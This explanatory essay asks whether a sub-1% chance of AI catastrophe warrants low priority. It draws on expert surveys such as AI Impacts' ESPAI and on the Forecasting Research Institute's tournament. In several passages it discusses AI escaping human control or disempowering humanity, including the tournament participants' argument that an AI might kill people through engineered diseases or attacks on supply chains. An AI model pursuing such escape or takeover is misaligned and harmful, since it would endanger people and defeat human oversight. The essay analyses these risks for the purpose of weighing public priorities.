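# Does a below-1% chance of AI catastrophe justify low priority? Small probabilities, expert surveys and forecasting practice

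## What the claim says and how it is built

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think that future systems could kill a large share or all of humanity, either because somebody uses them to make weapons or because the systems escape human control. Others think this is so unlikely that it deserves little public money or political attention. They often argue that the chance is below 1%, so governments and researchers should address other problems first. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on the evidence for the number and partly on how people should respond to a chance of that size.

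Insiders call a personal estimate of this kind P(doom), short for "probability of doom", and published estimates cover nearly the whole scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Press lists since 2024 have put Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, below 0.01%. The median AI researcher in a large 2023 survey answered 5%, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, have put extinction below 1%. An estimate below 1% is therefore not eccentric, but whether it justifies low priority is a separate question.

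### Two premises and a gap

Written out, the argument is short:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe is below 1%.
2. A possible harm with a chance below 1% warrants low priority.
3. So an AI catastrophe warrants low priority.

Anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 has to accept line 3, but people who reach the conclusion often leave it unclear which line they are relying on. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) complains that when colleagues dismiss AI risk, he usually can't tell whether they disagree with him about the facts (they think there is no significant risk) or about decisions (they think people should ignore the risk even though it exists).

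Line 2 can't stand as it is, because a low probability alone doesn't justify low priority. A passenger wouldn't board her plane if she heard it had a 1 in 200 chance of crashing, but she wouldn't worry about a 1 in 200 chance that her suitcase would arrive a day late. People offer three kinds of additional support for the rule.

Some say that the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is small. This explains the suitcase example, but it is much harder to apply to a harm that would kill everyone alive, since 1% of eight billion deaths is 80 million. The argument requires a probability far below 1%, or a reason to think that nothing anyone does will change that probability.

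Others hold that people may ignore a sufficiently small chance of harm, however large the harm would be. The cut-off is usually called a de minimis threshold. Using one avoids the multiplication but requires a reason for setting it at 1% rather than one in a million. The passenger's refusal to board suggests that most people set it well below 1% for deadly harms.

The remaining premise is that money and attention do more good elsewhere. This premise depends little on the 1% figure. Some critics of AI safety spending grant a 1% chance of superhuman AI within a decade for the sake of argument, but reply that the field already has plenty of money and that nobody can usefully research the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. The argument for low priority would hold even at 3% if they are right, and would be doubtful even at 0.3% if they are wrong.

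### What "low priority" could mean

The conclusion is as unclear as the rule, because "low priority" can mean different things. It can mean that nobody should spend anything on the problem, or that AI catastrophe ranks below pandemics or climate change while some research continues. It can also mean rejecting costly restrictions, such as a ban on large training runs or licences for powerful models, regardless of the research budget.

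These need different evidence. Ignoring the risk outright requires believing that even a small effort to study it would be wasted. Ranking AI against other problems requires comparable estimates for those problems as well as a figure for AI. The case for a restriction depends on how much burden it imposes and how much risk it removes, so someone who believes in a 5% chance of catastrophe can sensibly oppose a useless law, and someone who puts the chance at 0.5% can sensibly support a law that imposes little burden. According to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, some of the less worried industry leaders oppose "unnecessary guardrails" because they want the United States to control the most powerful models. That argument against restrictions rests on geopolitical competition, and it would take a separate argument to show that the risk deserves no research.

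### Reading a number below 1%

A probability of AI catastrophe expresses a degree of belief, that is, how confident a person is that it will happen. It can't be checked by repeated trials, as a coin's chance of landing heads can. The software engineer Jake Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. Someone at 1% is as confident of catastrophe as of drawing the only red ball from an urn of a hundred. Someone below 1% is therefore more than 99% sure that catastrophe won't happen, which is a stronger claim than it looks.

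A degree of belief can rest on a lot of evidence or almost none, and one person can give more than one figure. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of AI catastrophe above 50% on his own reading of the problem and at 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. According to Axios, he also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess".

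Even a well-grounded probability is hard to use until the person giving it specifies the outcome. Some people use "doom" to mean literal human extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, counts extinction only. Forecasting studies generally ask about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of living people die within five years. "Existential catastrophe" includes extinction, but also outcomes where people survive and permanently lose their prospects or their say over the future. The choice of definition changes the estimate a lot. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a veteran of AI safety research, gave about 20% to an AI takeover and about 50% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Similarly, a person can consistently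 put the chance of extinction below 1% and the chance that 10% of people die well above 1%.

Whether line 1 is true may also depend on the deadline. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague experts, which is to tie the forecast to something objective, set a date and wait. Harford concedes that this is not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is that everybody dies. He cites a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Line 1 is true on the 2030 figure, but the 2050 figure doesn't settle it, because a chance below 5% could be above or below 1%.

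"Below 1%" conveys little without a date. A steady risk of 0.9% *a year* adds up to about an even chance by 2100, whereas 1% *by 2100*, spread evenly, is about one chance in 7,400 a year. Both calculations assume a constant annual risk, though real AI risk is unlikely to stay constant.

Some estimates also assume that a particular technology arrives. The 50% given by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, applies only if somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Suppose a sceptic gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving by some date and a 15% chance of killing everyone if it does. Her overall figure is 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%. That puts her in the "below 1%" camp, even though she thinks superintelligence would be very dangerous.

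The assumption that matters most for priority is that people will intervene to prevent a catastrophe. The developer known as 15, who founded the voice-synthesis site 15.ai, wrote in September 2026 that his chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is below 1% because he expects humanity always to find ways to intervene. That forecast is sensible, but it is a poor reason not to intervene, just as a low number of fire deaths in a city with a good fire brigade is a poor reason to close the fire stations. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues more generally that if optimistic forecasters are predicting that governments will curb the technology, their optimism can't show that curbs are unnecessary.

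### Who holds it, and on what ground

LeCun comes closest to asserting line 1 in its pure form. Alongside the figure below 0.01%, press accounts report him saying that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid, and Axios quotes him as calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". (The nuclear comparison doesn't imply a chance below 1%, since someone who gave nuclear war 10% could agree with it and still put AI at 3%.) He supports his low number with an engineering argument. He has said that worrying about superhuman AI now is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, and that engineers will make AI safe by repeated refinement, with mistakes that may hurt some people but won't end humanity. The argument depends on that last claim. Refinement worked for aircraft because each crash left engineers alive to study it, and his opponents dispute that the first serious failure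 of a superhuman system would do the same.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, also uses an asteroid comparison, but to make a point about priority. The researchers call extinction by rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and give no percentage. They argue that although an asteroid strike is a known danger, societies spend little on preventing it and are right to put clean energy first. The low probability of extinction is part of their argument, but they rely more on the claim that other harms, such as surveillance, manipulation and military misuse, are more pressing. Laws, research money and attention are finite, and they fear that talk of extinction will use them up.

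Richards and colleagues add a reason to wait. They argue that AI depends on people for power, chips and raw materials, and could do without them only after somebody had fully automated mining, shipping, construction and chip-making. Each step would be a visible checkpoint. This argument is serious, but it works only if people notice the checkpoints and are willing to stop at them. Richards and colleagues want some research on the risk to continue, and object only to making extinction a "global priority" on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

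That phrase comes from a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed on 30 May 2023. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, on the site of the research group fast.ai. They don't estimate the probability of extinction, and they allow that the year's advances may have raised it. They write that other AI risks are "as important" and "much more urgent". They suppose that most signatories believe runaway AI is a way off, and argue that harms already under way should therefore come first. That was a reasonable reading of the signatories in 2023, but it fits less well now that some of the people worried about runaway AI warn that it could arrive within the next few years.

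Distrust of all numbers is a separate ground, and it is hard to combine with the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, hold that nobody can produce a figure fit for government use, although they grant that a believable 10% over a few decades would make the issue a top priority. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and, consistently, warns against discounting the fears completely. Someone who rejects Hubinger's 10% (below) because no method supports it has to reject 0.5% for the same reason, and so cannot assert line 1.

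In an open letter reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the extinction risk from AI exaggerated. He names bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unchecked AI agents as the real dangers, and asks for careful safety engineering under independent oversight. The letter is addressed to the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction at 20%. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, arguing mainly that Pinker has repeatedly underestimated how far AI would improve, which is a dispute about line 1.

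By then estimates of 10% and more had become front-page news. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* reports that his post had more than 125 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI act as people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that this was his personal view, and he later called the risk from present models low. L.A. Times editors changed his horizon to "this decade" in the summary above their article, which shortened it from ten years to about four. Christiano, newly on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave no figure but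 wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Harford reports that Hinton found 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do anytime soon, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, and Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that he saw no credible near-term path to extinction. Nearly all of this was about line 1. A reader who decided that Hubinger's 10% was twenty times too high would still be left with a 0.5% chance and no guidance about how to respond to it.

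### "Even a 1% chance is enough"

The opposite claim is incomplete in the same way. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, told Fortune (2025) that extinction and similar events would be so bad that even a 1% chance of them is "not acceptable". Even if he is right about how bad they would be, it doesn't follow that anyone should put AI first, because several dangers may pass the same test. The AI forecasters whom Harford cites put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. Nor does it follow that a given measure is worth its cost, because a risk can be unacceptable even if nobody knows how to lower it.

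The phrase "even a 1% chance" can introduce a number that nobody has defended. Chappell does defend a 1% figure, but it is the chance that, within a decade, people develop a technology they can't be confident humanity would survive. The chance of the catastrophe itself could be a good deal lower. He draws a correspondingly moderate conclusion, that such a risk warrants urgent investigation and investment in precautions. This rules out ignoring the risk but leaves open how it ranks against other priorities and which restrictions are worth having.

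Gowers comes closer to the missing premise when he defends a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. He writes that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That figure is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, because a thousandth of eight billion people is eight million. But for someone who puts the risk at 0.5%, this would be a fifth of the entire risk, which is a large reduction to expect from mathematicians. If the institute instead removed a thousandth of that 0.5% risk, it would save 40,000 lives in expectation, which is two hundred times fewer but still a large number for one institute.

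## What surveys of AI researchers have found

People who dispute an estimate below 1% often point to AI researchers, whose median answer in 2023 was 5%. That figure is from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace and her research project, AI Impacts, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The researchers answered four differently worded questions, none of them about extinction alone, and their answers varied a great deal. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, newspapers in January 2024 nevertheless reported the result as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

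### Whom AI Impacts asked in 2023, and what

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe how they ran the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the results. They gathered the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research (five conferences and a journal) and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. In October 2023 they invited these people to take a survey of about 15 minutes and offered them $50. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of those invited, 2,778 people (15%) took part.

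Grace and colleagues asked every respondent about the overall impact of AI. They told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

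Each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. About half got the general question of how likely "future AI advances" are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter got a question about the same outcome, but with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. The remaining quarter got the general question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

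| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact: "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer, so at least half of the respondents to the general question gave 5% or more. The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers, which raise the mean but have little effect on the median. In an earlier post, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace (2023) also warns against misreading "median 5%" as 5% of researchers expecting disaster.

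On the impact question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So a researcher who thinks AI will probably do more good than harm doesn't necessarily put the chance of catastrophe below 1%.

### How many researchers are below 1%

The share of researchers who put the chance below 1% matters more to the below-1% argument than the median estimate does. In the 2023 survey, that share was at most 42%, because 58% of respondents to the impact question gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The 42% also includes everyone who answered 1, 2, 3 or 4%. At most 36% can have answered zero, since 64% gave a chance above zero to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome.

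AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, under a title describing advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The Czech site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same median and a mean of 18%.

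Hanania also reports the quartiles, which were 1%, 10% and 25%. A lower quartile of 1% means that at least a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, but no more than a quarter answered below 1%. The share below 1% is smaller if many people in the bottom quarter answered exactly 1%.

Some of those who wrote 1% may actually think the chance is lower. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her reply to critics of the method, Grace says she wouldn't be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She doesn't think this affects the median, because someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. That seems right, so only a minority of publishing AI researchers think the chance is below 1%.

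### Whether researchers have become more worried

The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the answers overall changed much less. Across the three extinction questions combined, about 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. Because many people answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher, so a shift of four or five respondents in every hundred was enough to double it. The mean on the general question rose by about two percentage points, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

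Answers to the impact question, which AI Impacts has used since 2016, show no steady rise either. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 20% for an extremely good one. Grace found that by 2022 the median for the extremely good outcome had halved to 10%, and the share of respondents giving the extremely bad one at least 50% had grown from 3% to 9%. In the year after ChatGPT's release, the mean for the extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median for the extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout.

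In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two of the same conferences about the same five outcomes. The median probability their 524 participants gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2%, as cited by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts found 5% both before and after that survey, so 5% should not be treated as a fixed figure for the field. Even the lower figure is twice the 1% in the argument.

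Surveys that asked other questions are harder to compare. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of 327 participants, 36% agreed. But "plausible" can mean anything from one chance in a thousand to a strong expectation, so someone who put the chance at 0.5% could honestly have answered either way. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". This is consistent with ESPAI, whose respondents were also mostly optimists.

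### The people who didn't answer

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take its survey. A commenter on the resulting paper, Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspected that unconcerned researchers were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. If so, the published median estimate of the risk is too high, and the share of researchers who put the risk below 1% is too low.

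Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that most people couldn't decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction, because the invitation doesn't mention risk. People could still leave after looking at the first questions, and 492 of the 3,270 who opened the 2023 survey did. But extinction comes up only on the third page, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. The median would stay at 5% even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried of all and the least worried 5% of the rest then skipped the extinction question.

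Recipients may also have recognised AI Impacts or its affiliations and guessed the subject. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. The response rates were about the same (8–9% before reminders), though she admits that this was not a careful experiment.

For the 2023 survey, the researchers also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. These gaps could distort the results only if the underrepresented groups hold different views. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median on the extinction questions, 5%. Women expected fewer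 extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia gave a median of 10% and were somewhat less likely to respond, so correcting for this would raise the estimate.

The most experienced respondents were slightly less pessimistic. Among those with at least 20 years in their field, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Their median estimate was therefore a little under 5%, and they were still far from agreeing that the chance is below 1%.

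Grace's best evidence comes from respondents with no particular interest in the subject. Those who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole group, while those who had thought a lot had a median of 9%. Only about a tenth of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. The 5% median therefore can't be the result of a small group of worried enthusiasts being especially eager to respond.

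This doesn't cover researchers who have considered the extinction argument, think it silly and delete any email that seems related to it. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts let non-respondents give their reasons through a link, but only twelve did. Two of them said their reasons included avoiding consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that attitude is.

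In 2024, about 10% of the researchers invited to take the survey responded, and at most a quarter of respondents answered below 1%. For the median of everyone invited to be below 1%, about 53% of nonrespondents would have to hold that view, at least twice the share among respondents. A gap that large is possible, and demographic checks can't rule it out, but AI Impacts found no evidence of one. A smaller bias, with a true median of 3% instead of 5%, seems quite possible, but the median would still be above 1%.

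### What respondents had in mind

One fair criticism of the impact question is that it asks respondents to assume that machines better than humans at every task will exist. A researcher who doubts this must set that doubt aside, so her answer will be higher than the overall probability she gives to such machines causing a catastrophe.

The three extinction questions don't contain that assumption, however, and the answers to them were no lower. If the assumption had been inflating the figures, people should have given lower answers without it. Half of the respondents also considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, so AI Impacts didn't prime everyone to think about extinction first.

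The phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" creates a bigger difficulty, because a respondent can answer 10% while putting literal extinction well below 1%. Grace concedes that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two, and that the share for literal extinction may be small. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those.

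ESPAI therefore can't refute the claim that the chance of everyone dying is below 1%. It is evidence against the further claim that AI researchers see no serious chance of a permanent disaster. The distinction between extinction and other permanent disasters gives the low-priority argument only limited support, since few people would dismiss a 5% chance that humanity permanently loses control of its affairs.

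Only the 100-year question has a deadline, which makes it the easiest to compare with other forecasts. Its median was also 5%, and 41% of respondents gave at least 10%. The general question, which has no time limit, also covers later disasters, so its answers should be at least as high, and they were somewhat higher.

The median probability respondents gave for a catastrophe through loss of control was 10%, but the median for AI ending or disempowering humanity in any way was 5%. These medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways this could happen and can't be more likely than all of them together. The 2022 survey had the same pattern. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, and the difference in the share who answered 10% or more (51% against 47%) could partly be chance. Still, describing how the disaster would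 happen may have made it seem more likely, so quoting the 10% without the 5% could mislead.

### Whether AI researchers are the right people to ask

Knowing how to build AI systems is different from knowing how to forecast their effects on the world. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that specialists have often forecast poorly, that no established method exists for questions of this kind, and that the answers differ so much that most respondents must be far from the truth.

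The answers about timing show how unstable such numbers can be. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the corresponding date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The answers also depended on the question format. Respondents asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% put the milestone for tasks 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by given years put it 34 years away. The combined forecast for all tasks also moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

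If changing a question's format can double the estimated time until machines can do a task, it could plausibly double or halve an estimated probability of extinction. That would put the median of 5% between 2.5% and 10%. Only an error of more than a factor of five would bring it below 1%. The answers on timing don't rule out an error that large, because the risk of extinction is a much less familiar question than when machines will be able to do a given task.

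A separate survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little contact with the basic ideas of AI safety. This makes both the low and the high estimates less reliable. It also somewhat weakens Grace's evidence on non-response, because the respondents who show that the sample isn't full of activists had hardly thought about the question before answering it.

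In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates on the extinction questions, with a median of 9% against 5% for those who had thought less. A table in the appendix shows a far bigger gap on the impact question, where 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. But the same appendix lists a median of 5% for people who had thought more, which is hard to reconcile with 71% of them being above 10%, so the larger gap deserves little weight. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, but it may also be that worried people think about it more.

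Grace calls the survey answers rough estimates that should prompt more dedicated analysis, and warns against acting on the exact numbers. She thinks they are mainly useful for countering the belief that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. That belief would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true, but the survey disproves it. She adds that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on some view of its dangers, even if nobody states that view as a percentage. If politicians don't use the researchers' guesses, they will be relying on their own.

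Taken that way, the survey is decent evidence of what researchers believe but weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. A sceptic can still hold that the chance is below 1%, but she can't claim that the profession agrees with her, and she has to explain why so many people close to the technology are wrong. Supporters of the 5% figure also need an argument for it, since a median of hurried guesses doesn't measure the risk.

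### Who runs and pays for the survey

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey. Both also support work on reducing the risks of advanced AI, so critics have grounds to suspect that the survey promotes that cause. In the FAQ, Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to satisfy the donor.

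Funding is probably less of a concern than the researchers' own views. People who run a project on AI risk tend to think the risk matters, and this can shape which questions they ask even when they are honest. Grace and colleagues limited this problem in the 2023 survey by registering their analysis in advance, publishing the anonymised answers and putting the paper through peer review at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Anyone who distrusts the medians can recompute them. The open data can't show how people would have answered questions written by a more sceptical team, but Zhang and colleagues' result of 2% suggests that even the same question can produce a lower figure when a different team asks it.

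### Groups that are more worried than the profession

People who work on AI safety give higher estimates. A February 2026 poll of 59 leaders and thinkers in the field, taken shortly before they attended a summit on existential risk, found a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People rarely devote a career to a danger they consider negligible, so a high number was almost guaranteed. These respondents know the arguments better than most ESPAI respondents, but they are also the people those arguments persuaded. The poll measures how worried the field's leaders are, but it provides little evidence about whether they are right.

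Interviews with staff at the leading AI companies have a similar problem. SMARTmania describes a 2026 series by the non-profit Palisade Research, which interviewed twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and calls that number absurdly high. Palisade concedes that the group isn't representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

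According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where it finds names. These researchers see the newest systems first, and those who appear in the interviews largely chose to take part. Nobody can tell from either source whether the typical engineer at such a company would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% or 20%. The broad survey was also published more than 18 months after it was conducted, a long delay given that respondents had brought their forecasts forward by five years between one round and the next.

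### Why so few name extinction as their main concern

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and got a result that looks like the opposite of ESPAI's. Portfolio reports that only about 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. AI Impacts, which is not a neutral judge here, criticises the study because its response rate was 4%, it was less transparent about how it chose whom to invite, and it apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

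Even if the 3% is exactly right, it doesn't conflict with a median of 5% or 10%, because the London team asked what worries people most, while AI Impacts asked how likely an outcome is. A researcher who gives a permanent catastrophe a 10% chance this century may also think a flood of convincing fake videos is nearly certain this year, and she may well name the videos as her main concern. An open question also elicits whatever comes to mind first, whereas AI Impacts asked respondents specifically for the probability of extinction. It would be as wrong to report that 97% of researchers dismiss extinction as to report that 5% of them expect it.

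ESPAI respondents rank their worries in much the same order. In 2023 AI Impacts gave 1,345 of them eleven scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. In 2024, 83% said the same, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with badly set goals and 43% for AI that causes a catastrophe. These ratings mix how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, as Grace and colleagues point out, so they can't be read as probabilities. More than half of the researchers who answered another question in 2023 thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

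Many researchers therefore reject the premise that the chance is below 1% and still don't put catastrophe first. Whether they accept the conclusion that it deserves low priority depends on what "low priority" means. Very few seem to think the danger deserves no effort. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016, and Portfolio gives 72% for 2024. But AI Impacts' examples of such research include work on making AI decisions easier to understand as well as research on long-term existential risk, and some supporters may have had only the former in mind.

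AI Impacts summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. That is close to the position of Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, who grant that the danger may be real and put present harms first. A person can hold that position whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 0.5%.

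Researchers are most divided about slowing down. AI Impacts asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% preferred a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one, although half of the sample gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The share wanting "much slower" progress rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted during 2026, but the new survey also sampled different people and asked whether they wanted development to slow or stop, rather than which pace would make them most optimistic.

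## What forecasting tournaments and panels have found

ESPAI respondents spent about 15 minutes on their answers and received no reward for accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that works with Philip Tetlock, sought more careful estimates by bringing superforecasters and specialists together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants had four months to debate, and FRI paid them for good forecasts and good reasons. By the end, the typical superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century below 1%, while the typical AI specialist put it above 1%.

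### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, just over half of them superforecasters. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate, or people who study extinction risks in general. Over four stages, participants gave forecasts with reasons, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also summarized its members' main arguments.

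FRI can pay for accuracy on a question that closes in 2024, but no one would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and a prize due in 2100 would motivate few people alive today. For dates after 2030, FRI therefore rewarded participants who best predicted the answers of other superforecasters and experts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

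The median forecasts below come from the write-up of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute. "Catastrophe" again means more than 10% of people dying within five years, and "extinction" means fewer than 5,000 people left.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
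| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

### Below 1% on some questions, above it on others

Superforecasters and experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1% by 2030 and above 1% by 2100. For 2050, the experts' estimate is above 1% and the superforecasters' is below it. For extinction, the superforecasters stay below 1% at every date, while the experts exceed it by 2050. Citing superforecasters for a "below 1%" chance this century is therefore accurate for extinction, but not for a disaster that kills 800 million people or more.

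Forecasters give extinction a lower probability than catastrophe, partly because killing everyone is so hard. Participants with low forecasts argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI would have little reason to devote resources to hunting down millions of people in remote places. Those with higher forecasts argued that an AI could try many methods, such as engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

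Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe with mass deaths by 2100, nearly twice the chance they gave AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction (0.38% against 0.074%), and more likely to do so than any other danger the Forecasting Research Institute asked about.

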